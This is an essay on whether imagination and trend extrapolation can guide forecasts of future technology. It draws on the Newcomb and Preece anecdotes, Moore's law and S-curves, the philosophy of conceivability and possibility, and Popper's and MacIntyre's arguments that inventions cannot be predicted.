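# Imagination and Extrapolation as Guides to Future Technology

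## What it means to imagine a future technology and call it possible

Technological forecasting is the attempt to judge which machines and techniques people will have, when they will have them and what will follow. Two of its oldest tools are imagination and extrapolation. Inventors, novelists and planners imagine a future technology by picturing it in some detail, while forecasters extrapolate by measuring past progress and assuming it will continue. Extrapolation owes much of its prestige to computing, where the number of transistors on a chip doubled at a fairly steady rate for decades. People disagree about how far to trust either tool, partly because they use "possible" to mean several quite different things.

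In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted mistaken verdicts of "impossible" into two classes. Arsov (2025) reproduces long extracts from a later edition in *Quotes*. Someone who has all the relevant facts but cannot see where they lead commits a failure of nerve. *Arthur C. Clarke*, an abridged online reprint of the book's second chapter, describes the failure of imagination, in which a person reasons correctly from the known facts while vital ones remain undiscovered, and does not admit that they might exist. Clarke's example was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemistry of the stars. Astronomers later learned to read it from the stars' light with the spectroscope.

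Two anecdotes usually illustrate the pair, one about flight and one about the telephone. Both need some correction.

### Newcomb and the flying machine

The astronomer Simon Newcomb was one of the most prominent American scientists around 1900. According to Clarke, he "proved" flight impossible just as the Wright brothers were mounting an engine on wings. When he heard that they had succeeded, he supposedly replied that such a machine could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

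Newcomb did write that the materials, machines and forces then known could not be combined in any way that would let men fly far, and he thought the proof of this as complete as any in physics. He included the sentence near the end of an essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Project Gutenberg), a collection published in 1906, more than two years after the Wrights had flown. Today in Science History dates the essay to a magazine of 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the flight, but credits the sentence only to the book, so it is unclear whether he wrote it before the flight.

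The sequel about the passenger is doubtful. The nearest match is in *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), where Newcomb wrote that even with some revolutionary discovery a flying machine could not "do more than carry its owner". He wrote this before there was any success to react to. He does seem to have remained a sceptic. In May 1908 a New Zealand newspaper quoted him comparing the difficulties of flight to those of building a structure exempt from the laws of mechanics (Dominion, 1908).

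Newcomb's argument, which rested mainly on a scaling law, was better than the anecdote suggests. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold, because weight is proportional to volume. Its wing area increases only fourfold, so each pound of machine has half as much wing to hold it up. Newcomb inferred that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's toy carrying nothing heavier than an insect, and that a machine able to carry a man would require a new metal or a new force.

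The law is correct but leaves out speed. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can still hold itself up if it flies √2 times as fast, or about 41 percent faster. Newcomb knew that a wing at a given angle will bear any weight if it moves fast enough. He estimated that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at no more than a few hundred feet a second. He then raised the need for speed as another objection, since a pilot who stopped would fall "a dead mass".

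Clarke's diagnosis of a lack of nerve only partly fits Newcomb. Clarke was right that pioneers such as George Cayley and Octave Chanute had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. But he also wrote that Newcomb did not understand the principles of aerodynamics, which is a plainer fault than lack of nerve. Newcomb's claim was also narrower than "flight is impossible". According to *The Langley‐Newcomb brouhaha over the flying machine* (Carter and Carter, 2005), he argued that the necessary technology was not then available. He left room for discoveries that would change the answer, including control over gravity.

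### Preece and the telephone

In a talk from about 1970 on life in 2001, Clarke told a story about a parliamentary inquiry in Victorian London at which someone asked the chief engineer of the Post Office about the telephone. The engineer supposedly answered that the Americans needed it, but the British had plenty of messenger boys.

The story is right in substance but wrong in several details. The witness was William Preece, who was then "electrician" to the Post Office and only later its chief engineer. Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009) reprints the exchange, from 2 May 1879. Asked whether the public would largely adopt the telephone, Preece replied, "I think not." He suspected that accounts of its use in America were a little exaggerated, and added that Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind". Clarke's snappier line is not in the transcript. Parliament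 had set up the committee to consider schemes for electric light, not the telephone, as the record in UK Parliament's *Lighting by Electricity* shows.

Preece's remark was also fairly sensible in 1879. Kay (2015) reports in *Troublesome telephony* that a telephone subscription in most British towns cost £15 to £20 a year until 1891. The youngest telegraph boys in London earned 7 shillings a week, or about £18 a year, and could also carry parcels. A Leeds solicitor gave notice on his telephone because he could have visited nine out of ten of the people he rang in less time than it took to get through. Ten years after Preece spoke, the largest British company had 23,585 lines, so the public at large had hardly adopted the telephone.

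Preece was wrong in the longer run, and Kay's account suggests why. How useful a telephone is to one person depends on who else has one, so comparing it with messenger boys at 1879 prices reveals little about a country in which most people can be reached by telephone. Preece knew that the telephone worked, and by 1879 he could have gone to America and watched people use it, but he missed what people would do with it. Comte lacked a fact that had not yet been discovered, since in 1835 nobody had shown that the lines in a star's spectrum reveal its chemistry. Clarke's "failure of imagination" thus covers failing to foresee uses as well as lacking facts, though the two are not much alike.

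### Five claims that "it is possible" can make

Newcomb misjudged what people could build. Preece misjudged what would come of something they had built already. Calling both of them wrong about "the possible" hides the difference, because a person who says that a future technology is possible may mean any of the following:

- The description of it is consistent, that is, free of contradiction.
- The laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone could ever make it (physical possibility).
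- People could build it with means that exist or that they could develop from existing ones (technical feasibility).
- Someone will build it by a stated date.
- It will have the effects that people imagine for it.

Anything people can build must be physically possible, and anything physically possible must have a consistent description. But a technology can have a consistent description without being physically possible, or be physically possible without people being able to build it. Its effects are a separate question, since a machine can be built when predicted and still disappoint people. The evidence for these claims can differ greatly, as it did for heavier-than-air aircraft in 1900.

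Consistency needs only thought. "A machine heavier than air that carries a person through it under power" contains no contradiction. Some descriptions do: mathematicians had proved that no one can construct a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass, and Newcomb wondered whether flight might turn out to be a problem of that class. It could not have been, since a contradiction would have shown up in the description and not in the workshop. (Philosophers dispute whether being able to conceive of a thing shows anything beyond this.)

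Evidence that a technology is physically possible can come from calculations based on known laws or, better still, from an example in nature. Birds show that something heavier than air can fly. Newcomb objected that a man weighs more than any bird that flies. That is a fair point against arguing from birds alone, but his own estimate for the ten-foot surface answered it. Before anyone had flown, *Scientific American*'s *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* rightly distinguished theory from practice, noting that the question had been answered "theoretically, in the affirmative" many times and in practice only in the negative.

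In 1900, the open question about mechanical flight was whether it was technically feasible, and nobody could settle that on paper. The answer depended on the weight of engines, the strength of materials and the control of a machine in moving air, so the evidence had to come from trials. Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian* recounts that Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-driven models for distances of up to 4,200 feet in 1896. In an article that Library of America (2013) reprinted, Langley announced that he had demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight" and left its "commercial and practical development" to others.

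That was too quick, because the models carried nobody, and Newcomb's scaling law applied to exactly the step from a model to a machine with a man in it. In 1898 the War Department gave Langley $50,000 to build a full-sized machine, which failed in 1903. In *Chanute Experiments*, Chanute insisted on testing full-sized machines with an operator aboard, because models seldom fly twice alike and "cannot relate the vicissitudes" they have met. His gliders showed that a person could ride a winged machine and land it, which bore directly on Newcomb's worry about stopping. By 1900, Langley's engines and Chanute's gliders together gave decent but inconclusive grounds for thinking an aircraft feasible.

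Predicting when a technology will arrive takes different evidence than showing that it is possible. It depends on how fast the work is going, who is paying for it, and how accurate dated forecasts have been in similar cases. Knowing the machine well is not enough. In a 1908 speech included in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". Hardly anyone alive was better placed to judge, yet the brothers flew two years later. Wright said the shock had kept him from making any predictions since. Clarke declined to give dates in *Profiles of the Future*: "My only concern is with what, not with when." He was less careful in his talk, where he said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, which did not happen.

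Predicting a technology's effects requires evidence about costs, rival technologies and users' habits, much of which does not exist until the technology does. Newcomb doubted that flying from Boston to New York would be any faster or cheaper than taking the train. He also pointed out that getting a pair of shoes from a New York shop to the buyer's home cost more than shipping them across the Atlantic, so a quicker crossing would save little. This reasoning is good for a machine that carries only its owner, but it failed because the machine changed. A century later, Carter and Carter note, airlines were about to fly an aircraft with room for as many as 840 passengers.

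### Imagining, supposing and extrapolating

People reach these judgments in different ways. Supposing something means only taking it as a premise and seeing what follows. This requires no mental picture, and the premise may even be absurd, as when a mathematician supposes that someone has squared the circle in order to derive a contradiction. People can also imagine something, which means representing a situation in some detail without taking it to be actual. Newcomb did this when he described a man taking his wings from the corner of the vestibule and setting off for New York, and again when he described the pilot who cannot stop.

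Imagining a technology is more useful than supposing it exists, and also riskier, because imagining requires more detail. Someone can suppose that men can fly without thinking about landing, but picturing a man in the air at several hundred feet a second immediately raises the question of how he will land. Newcomb had to fill in that picture from what he knew, and he did not know how a pilot might come down safely. A difficulty that seems vivid may therefore be a real problem with the machine or only a gap in the knowledge of the person imagining it.

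Extrapolation continues the trend of a quantity measured over time, and it doesn't require a picture of the future technology. The most important trend for technology is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. People usually quote the interval as two years. Writers also use the name loosely for any steady exponential fall in a technology's cost.

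Many processes that grow exponentially at first run into a limit, and their growth then slows, flattening into an S-curve. For example, suppose two hypothetical chips each start with 1,000 transistors. The first chip's count doubles every two years without end. The second's grows at almost the same pace at first but has a ceiling of 100,000, and its count after *t* years is 100,000 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−*t*/2)).

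| Year | Exponential growth | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 24,400 |
| 14 | 128,000 | 56,400 |
| 20 | 1,024,000 | 91,200 |

After six years the counts differ by about 7 percent, which an observer with noisy data could easily miss, but after twenty years they differ by a factor of eleven. A forecaster can therefore rarely tell from early measurements alone which curve the technology is on, and has to argue for one or the other from knowledge of what might limit it.

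Some statements sound like extrapolations but are not. In the same talk, Clarke said that the pace of technology was doubling every ten years, so 2001 was really as far off as the 1890s. He based this on no measured quantity, and the arithmetic is also wrong. If the amount of change doubles each decade, the eight decades from 1890 to 1970 bring 1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 128, or 255 units in all. The ninth decade brings 256, so the 1970s alone should have brought about as much change as the previous eight decades combined. The mistake is easy to make, and harder to notice when "pace" has no unit.

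### What would make such judgments reliable

A forecast about dates or effects is seldom certain, so a careful forecaster attaches a probability to it. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 100 separate events an 80 percent chance each and about 80 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if only 55 occur, the forecaster is overconfident. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. For example, if half of 100 proposed inventions eventually work, a forecaster who gave each one a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but has not helped anyone choose which to back.

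Imagination or extrapolation is reliable if it gives right answers often enough, on a named kind of question, to justify believing them. Naming the kind of question means specifying which of the five claims is at issue, and usually the field and the time span too. Wilbur Wright, for example, had excellent judgment about wings but was off by 48 years in his judgment about dates. How often is often enough depends on how the answer will be used. An investor who spreads money over fifty ventures can accept a success rate that would be too low for a city deciding where to put its only airport.

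Clarke's First Law is a claim about reliability in this sense. According to the law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. The law does not specify which kind of possibility the scientist has in mind. Clarke supported it with stories of eminent men who had been wrong, but such stories cannot show how often such scientists are wrong, because few people retell the cases in which the sceptic was right. Newcomb recalled one such case, in which Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to bring down rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd, but the scientists were right. A fair test would have to count verdicts like theirs along with Newcomb's, and researchers attempt this by scoring whole lists of old predictions.

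## Whether imagining something shows that it is possible

Lists of old predictions can show how often people who imagined a technology turned out to be right. They cannot show why picturing a machine should count as evidence in the first place. Philosophers have argued about that for almost three centuries, mostly over golden mountains and purple cows, but inventors rely on the same argument:

1. I can imagine device D working.
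2. Whatever someone can imagine in the right way is possible.
3. Therefore D is possible.

The argument is valid only if the inventor has imagined D "in the right way" and if "possible" means the same thing in the last two lines, and both conditions are hard to meet.

### Hume's maxim and Yablo's criterion

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume called it an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He reasoned that a golden mountain could exist because people can picture one, and that they judge a mountain without a valley to be impossible because they cannot picture it.

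In *Conceivability and possibility*, Berto and Schoonen (2017) point out that Hume's maxim contains two claims. The first is that whatever the mind clearly conceives comes with the idea that it could exist. The second is that nobody can imagine the impossible, which they think is false however the mind represents things. If imagining means having a sentence in one's head, people can imagine contradictions, because anyone who understands "this table is round" also understands "this table is not round" and can join the two with "and". If it means having a mental picture, the picture alone shows only shapes, colours and movements. It cannot show that John and Mary are second cousins. To imagine that, a person has to label the figures, and people can attach labels that could not be true.

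Imagined machines often have such labels. A person can picture a wheel that never stops turning, but the picture is the same whether a hidden motor drives the wheel or nothing does. Someone who takes it for a perpetual-motion machine has added the label "nothing drives it". That label is the only part that conflicts with physics, and the person has supposed it to be true without imagining it.

Stephen Yablo proposed a stricter test in 1993, which Daniel Dohrn quotes and defends in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*. A claim is conceivable for someone if they can imagine a complete world in which they would judge the claim to be true. Passing the test makes the claim appear possible but doesn't prove that it is, much as seeing a thing makes it appear to be there. Either appearance can mislead.

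Nobody can imagine every detail of a world, so Yablo distinguishes imagining a tiger that has some definite number of stripes from imagining each stripe. The first is enough when the number of stripes doesn't matter. It is hard to know which details matter, and Yablo gives no rule for deciding.

### Transparent iron

Peter van Inwagen argued in 1998 that when a claim is far from everyday life, people leave out the details that matter. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), he grants that we know about ordinary possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left. He compares our sense of the possible to judging distance by eye, which works well across a room but fails for the moon.

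Van Inwagen's best-known example is a sheet of solid iron, three inches thick, that one can see through. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote the passage in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. Someone tries to imagine this material by picturing a Nobel Prize ceremony where the new laureate thanks those who supported the long quest for transparent iron and holds up what looks like a chunk of glass. Van Inwagen says that this person has imagined a world, but neither one that contains transparent iron nor one that lacks it. The scene is equally consistent with a real discovery, a spoof ceremony or a fraud. To imagine the iron itself, one would have to imagine its structure in as much detail as physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity.

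The lack of any known contradiction in "transparent iron" doesn't show that it is possible either. Van Inwagen compares this to a map that marks some islands "uninhabitable" but doesn't claim to mark every uninhabitable island. Even if all the marks are reliable, an unmarked island may still have no water.

The usual objection is that his standard is too high. Heimir Geirsson noted that nobody can describe the molecules of the table in its new position either, so by the same reasoning we would not know that it could have stood there. Geirsson also gave the example of a record player with no background noise, which most people would call possible, though hardly anyone could say how it would work. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object instead to the demand that we imagine a whole world, because it is far from obvious that there are any possible worlds. That may be right, but it doesn't help with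 a device, because an engineer still needs to know whether light will get through the iron, even if there are no possible worlds.

Dohrn's reply to van Inwagen is more useful. He accepts that a possible thing must fit into a complete reality, but argues that we may leave details unspecified when the imagined case is similar enough to actual ones. We have moved many tables, and their molecules never prevented it, so we can assume that this table would move as the others did. For the record player, he relies on existing techniques for singling out and smoothing unwanted sound waves in place of the details he cannot supply, and imagines an old-fashioned player inside a soundproof bubble that removes the noise and lets the music pass.

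Dohrn admits that nobody can say exactly how similar an imagined case must be to actual ones. He borrows John Maynard Keynes's example of whether a book bound in red morocco is more like one in blue morocco or one in red calf. He also thinks confidence should fall as the imagined case becomes less similar. On this account, the argument for transparent iron is weak. Glass is a poor precedent because metals are opaque largely due to electrons that move freely through them, and glass has almost no such electrons.

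The record player example is also weaker than it looks. Crackle and music can occupy the same frequencies, and Dohrn's bubble works only if something can tell them apart. Dohrn himself makes a related point against another philosopher, Peter Hawke, that several things may each be possible without being possible together. Machines often fail for this reason. Still, Dohrn's reply seems right about where the evidence comes from. The belief that a quiet record player is possible is supported mostly by knowledge of actual sound equipment, and picturing one is a way of applying that knowledge.

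### The kind of possibility that imagining reaches

Even if someone imagines a device in full detail and concludes that it is possible, it is still unclear which of the several senses of "possible" applies.

David Chalmers has defended one of the strongest modern versions of Hume's maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) classes it as an entailment account, on which the right kind of conceiving guarantees possibility rather than just providing evidence for it. This kind of conceiving requires constructing a situation in which the claim holds, and the result must survive any amount of further reasoning. Even then, Chalmers claims only that the thing is metaphysically possible, which means roughly that a god could have created a world containing it.

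He considers it very implausible that everything we can conceive of is naturally possible, meaning allowed by the laws of nature. His example is an object that travels faster than a billion metres per second, more than three times the speed of light. The idea seems coherent, and a god might have made a world with different laws in which things move that fast, but in our world they cannot.

The encyclopedia describes the standard picture as three nested ovals, with logical possibility the largest, metaphysical possibility inside it, and physical possibility inside that. A newer entry, also called *The Epistemology of Modality*, lists technological possibility separately. Its example is that one cannot travel from Rome to New York in less than three hours, a trip that no law of nature forbids.

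The claim that whatever we can imagine is possible is most plausible for metaphysical possibility, but a machine has to be physically possible and technically feasible. An inventor who argues from imagination therefore risks confusing these kinds of possibility. Someone who has coherently imagined a starship that travels faster than light has learned at most that such a ship is metaphysically possible, which is not a reason to fund it.

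In a passage that the Finnish paper *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa* quotes, van Inwagen concedes that a philosopher imagining transparent iron might properly let Planck's constant vary, along with the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism. These constants help determine how matter behaves, and a materials scientist has to take them as they are. Letting them vary might make transparent iron easier to imagine, but it would not help anyone who wanted a window made of it.

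Robert Nozick suggested that evolution fitted imagination to local possibilities, such as an object being somewhere else or moving faster than it does now. If so, we should expect it to do well with small changes to familiar things, but we have no particular reason to trust it with strange ones. This is a conjecture, but it agrees with van Inwagen's comparison to judging distances by eye.

### Testing machines in the mind

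Yet some inventors clearly learn from imagining. Amy Kind argues that they can do so because they imagine under constraints. She and Peter Kung distinguish between the transcendent use of imagination, which takes people away from the real world through fantasy and play, and the instructive use, which can teach them about it. To use imagination instructively, people must keep what they imagine consistent with the facts and give each change the consequences it would really have. Kind's examples include the inventor Nikola Tesla and Temple Grandin, a designer of livestock-handling equipment, who both described test-running their equipment in their heads.

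*The Feasibility Approach to Imagination as a Guide to Metaphysical Modality* (Dohrn, 2024) discusses Tesla's invention of a motor without a commutator, the rotating switch that keeps reversing the current in the turning coil. As a student in Graz, Tesla disagreed with his teacher, Poeschl, about whether such a motor could work. He built one machine after another in his mind and traced the currents through the coils. On a walk in Budapest, he realized that alternating currents that are out of step with each other produce a rotating magnetic field when they flow through fixed coils. This field drags the moving part of the motor around, so no commutator is needed. Tesla told his companion that he could see the motor running, almost silently.

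Dohrn uses the story to explain why people trust imagination as a guide to what is possible. He thinks the habit begins with practical problems. A runner meets a skunk, which can spray about six metres. The runner pictures the spray and a curved path that stays outside it, then follows the path. A climber looks at a rock face and mentally traces several blocked routes before finding one that seems climbable.

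The climber is the clearest example. She starts with only a vague idea of the difficulties. As she traces a particular route in her mind, she notices a smooth stretch and looks for a crack beside it. The crack leads to an overhang she had not considered, so she adjusts again. She could not have listed these obstacles at the start, because some of them matter only on certain routes. If she has taken account of them all, her feeling that a route is climbable is some evidence that it is.

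This account suits questions about technology because it concerns what people can do, and Tesla wanted to know whether people could build the motor. Dohrn also extends the account to metaphysics by asking how nature or a god might bring a thing about. This extension is less convincing, because a god's constraints are much harder to check than a climber's.

The evidence from Tesla is thin, however. It comes from a 1944 biography, and Dohrn does not claim that the story is historically accurate. He also mentions a more modest reading, in which electromagnetic theory provided all of Tesla's justification and the mental picture only helped him find the answer. Dohrn prefers the view that theory and picture justified the belief together, because existing theory had not settled the dispute with Poeschl. Either way, one success does not show how often this kind of imagining is right, and nobody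 seems to have counted the machines that worked in an inventor's imagination but failed when built.

### Where the constraints come from

If constraints make imagination informative, their source matters. *Core Imagination* (Boardman and Schoonen, 2025) explains why the imaginer cannot simply choose them. If I decide that nobody in my imagination may walk through walls, and then conclude from my imaginings that people can't walk through walls, I have learned nothing. Boardman and Schoonen borrow a comparison from Peter Langland-Hassan, who likens this to trying to get richer by handing oneself a dollar.

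Their solution is that imagination re-runs the thought processes people use for the real world, and so has the same limits. Some of these limits appear in infancy. In a 1986 experiment, Renée Baillargeon showed infants of six and eight months a toy car rolling down a ramp and behind a screen. The infants were surprised to see the car come out the other side if a block had been standing on the track, but not if the block had been behind the track. Adults keep the same expectations. Someone who has locked the car keys in the car and has a flight to catch will imagine taking a taxi or a train, but not reaching through the closed door.

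Boardman and Schoonen apply this to everyday possibilities, where it works well. It is much less help with a new technology. A person designing a door can use the expectation that solid things do not pass through each other or vanish from one place and appear in another, but that expectation gives no guidance about a rotating magnetic field. Tesla's constraints must have come mainly from what he had learned about electricity. Such knowledge need not be stated as rules. Dohrn cites Timothy Williamson's suggestion that people may store their everyday physics in a form they can use but not put into words, and a trained engineer's sense of how a machine will behave may be partly like that.

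For a new machine, then, the constraints have to come from known science and from experience with similar devices. Exploratory engineers try to supply the scientific constraints by calculation. Where neither science nor experience provides constraints, imagining harder will not help, because people can only draw on what they already know, consciously or not. Newcomb lacked the knowledge he needed about landing, and trials such as Chanute's were needed to supply it.

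People find it hard to notice what they have left out of an imagined scene. A climber who overlooks loose rock will feel just as sure of her route as one who has allowed for it. How easily people can picture something may also affect how likely it seems to them, which psychologists have studied in experiments. An inventor can check an imagined test by asking what could have made the machine fail in it. Imagining a machine running is no evidence that it would work if the inventor would have imagined it running whatever was inside it. When Tesla imagined a motor that ran, that was some evidence if other motors he imagined sometimes jammed or stood still.

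### From "I cannot imagine it" to "it is impossible"

People also use Hume's maxim in reverse, concluding that something is impossible after trying and failing to imagine it, as Hume did with a mountain without a valley. Derek Lam argues in *An Imaginative Person's Guide to Objective Modality* that this inference has a weakness that the inference to possibility lacks.

Suppose that I imagine a talking donkey and conclude that one is possible, then learn that I could imagine it only because someone had drugged my drink or because a surgeon was stimulating my brain. Lam thinks that if I really imagined the donkey, my reason for thinking it possible is as good as before. Perception is different, because if the drug had made me *see* a talking donkey, learning about the drug would destroy my reason to believe that one was there.

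Now suppose that I try to imagine something, fail, and conclude that it is impossible. If I then learn that a brain injury has damaged my imagination, this does undermine my conclusion, because the injury would have made me fail whether or not the thing was possible. So learning why I failed to imagine something can undermine the inference that it is impossible, even though learning what caused me to imagine something doesn't undermine the inference that it is possible.

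Lam takes this asymmetry as a starting point and explains it with a piece of probability theory. Let A be the claim that a talking donkey is possible, and B some evidence for it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

If A, the claim that talking donkeys are possible, has a probability of zero, then P(A | B) is also zero for any evidence B. So anyone who thinks there can be evidence for A must give A a probability above zero. Lam then applies David Lewis's principle that a person's degree of belief should match what they take the objective chance to be, and infers that this person ought to believe A has a chance above zero. Whatever has such a chance is possible, so it is possible that talking donkeys are possible. In the modal logic S4, whatever is possibly possible is possible. It follows that talking donkeys are possible, and that evidence for a possibility is always conclusive.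 The parallel argument about impossibility needs a stronger system, S5, in which whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Lam rejects S5, so evidence for impossibility can still be defeated.

Inferring a chance from a degree of belief seems unjustified, because a person may be unsure what the chance is. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true will give some probability to both its truth and its falsity, although mathematical truths hold necessarily, so one of the two has no chance. The asymmetry may be real even if this explanation of it fails.

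Lam argues that people who seem to imagine impossible things have misdescribed what they imagined. For example, someone who claims to have imagined finding a prime number in a range that contains none has imagined only their own reaction to finding one. (The range Lam gives, from 155,921 to 360,653, contains many primes, and there is always at least one between a whole number above 1 and its double. A range without primes would still support the argument.) Van Inwagen's example of the Nobel ceremony is similar, because a person who pictures a crowd applauding a machine has not yet pictured the machine working.

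The asymmetry is about metaphysical possibility, and it probably does not carry over fully to engineering, where the origin of an imagining matters to whether it is evidence of feasibility. Tesla's mental picture of a running motor was evidence that the motor could be built, because his knowledge of electricity had shaped the picture. If he had learned that the picture came from a drug and that his knowledge had played no part, he would have had good reason to go back and check it.

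The other half of Lam's point applies well to technology. Suppose an engineer has worked only with motors that have commutators and cannot imagine one without. The engineer's training explains the failure, just as the brain injury did. Years of handling one kind of motor would make any other kind hard to picture, whether or not it could work. Once the engineer sees this, the failure should count for very little as evidence that a motor without a commutator is impossible. The same goes for anyone whose sense of what machines can do comes from past machines, which includes nearly everybody.

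But this does not make experts' doubts worthless. An engineer may reject a perpetual-motion machine because it would break the law of conservation of energy, and that objection stands however the engineer came to think of it. Another engineer may doubt that a motor can work without a commutator because they know of fifty failed attempts to build one. The evidence would then be the failed attempts, not the engineer's inability to picture success. A sceptic who says "I can't see how it could work" should therefore be able to name the obstacle. Otherwise, the remark mainly shows the limits of what the sceptic can imagine.

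Traynor (2021), in *Beyond the limits of imagination*, argues that impossibility is only one explanation of a failure to imagine something, and that it must explain the failure better than the alternatives do. For example, nobody can clearly picture a figure with a thousand sides, but such figures are possible. He also argues that people can sometimes infer that something is possible even though they cannot imagine it, by imagining some evidence and asking what would best explain it.

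His clearest example is Sydney Shoemaker's argument that time could pass without anything changing. Nobody can imagine experiencing such a period, because having the experience would be a change. Shoemaker instead imagined a universe with three regions. The first freezes for one year in every three, the second for one year in every four, and the third for one year in every five. The inhabitants of the unfrozen regions can observe each local freeze. Since the least common multiple of 3, 4 and 5 is 60, the pattern implies that the whole universe freezes every sixtieth year, and that year passes without any change.

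Traynor's principle is that something is possible if there is a possible world whose observable facts make it reasonable to conclude that it is true there. He acknowledges that the principle has limits. The evidence does not prove that a total freeze occurs in the world Shoemaker described, because the pattern of freezes might break down every sixtieth year. Traynor concludes only that one occurs in some possible world. Both sides also have to agree that the imagined evidence is possible. For example, Isaac Newton argued for absolute space by imagining two spheres joined by a taut cord in an otherwise empty universe. He held that only rotation relative to space itself could explain the tension in the cord, but critics such as George Berkeley and Ernst Mach denied that there would be any tension.

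Traynor's third example is Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that within about fifty years a computer would imitate a person in conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Traynor reads this as an argument that thinking machines are possible, because thought would best explain such a performance. This argument has an advantage over Shoemaker's, because machines could produce the evidence under the actual laws of nature. Computers now hold such conversations every day, so people no longer have to imagine the evidence, but they still disagree about whether thought best explains it.

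## Whether an invention can be foreseen before it is made

In 1950, Turing predicted that computers would hold convincing conversations, though he could not have written a program that did so. Some philosophers argue that this kind of foresight has a logical limit, because anyone who knew enough about an invention to predict it would already have invented it. If they are right, nobody can predict much beyond what people could build now.

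### Popper's argument

Karl Popper gave the best-known version in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which one can predict a society's future. His argument has five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
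2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for predicting it.
5. Therefore historicism fails, because its basic aim is mistaken.

To support the second step, Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

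Popper said that he had ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it, and that one could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. The philosopher Richard McDonough also thinks the argument refutes only the forms of historicism that claim to be scientific. Some readers have taken the argument much more broadly. Routledge, which publishes the book, quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan as saying that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

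The first premise is true of history as a whole, but how much it matters depends on the forecast. New knowledge will have little effect on the number of 60-year-olds in ten years, and an airline that orders aircraft for delivery in five years relies mostly on existing designs.

The second premise is the weak one. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that it is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now. A professor could correctly tell a class that they can't answer the questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The essay grants that there will probably be many surprising discoveries. But this is a conclusion from experience, and experience might also show that some kinds of discovery are easier to foresee than others.

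The third premise also doesn't follow from the second, because people might be able to predict some consequences of future knowledge even if nobody can predict all of that knowledge. Popper's proof about predictors doesn't rule this out. Researchers in a laboratory may be unable to work out their results without doing the experiments, yet know quite well that they will have the results by June.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains Popper's separate objection to extrapolation. A law of nature holds everywhere, but a trend can slow down or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so he thought a trend alone could not support a prediction. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive. A forecaster can partly meet this objection by naming the conditions, as in "Chips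 will keep improving for as long as engineers can shrink transistors and customers will pay for the factories." Popper accepted conditional predictions of this kind. But the forecaster then has to judge how long those conditions will last, which may depend on future discoveries.

### MacIntyre's wheel

In 1981 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with an example he credited to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realizes with horror that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

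MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that "consists essentially in the elaboration of a radically new concept", as University of Turku's *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023) quotes him. People had imagined flying machines since the myth of Icarus, but MacIntyre did not count these as exceptions because the concept was not radically new. Anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas. He was also talking only about predictions with rational grounds, not lucky prophecies.

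Even on MacIntyre's own terms, people could have predicted aircraft. His argument is strongest for inventions like the wheel, where having the idea is a large part of the work, which isn't true of most machines. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate tail in 1799, more than a century before anyone flew a powered one.

It is also hard to say in advance which concepts are radically new. A successfully predicted invention will always look like a combination of familiar ideas, so forecasters can't use the argument to identify which inventions are beyond them. Still, it is a good reason to expect gaps in their lists of future inventions. Someone in 1800 could have predicted that people would one day send messages across an ocean in seconds, but could hardly have predicted radio, because nobody yet had the concept of an electromagnetic wave.

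MacIntyre also argued that it is logically impossible to write a program that predicts which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He relied on Alonzo Church's proof that no procedure can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. But Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all statements, and the program MacIntyre described would need to pick out only some of the provable ones. A program could search every proof up to a certain length. It could also give each open problem a probability, which would be useful if the probabilities were well calibrated.

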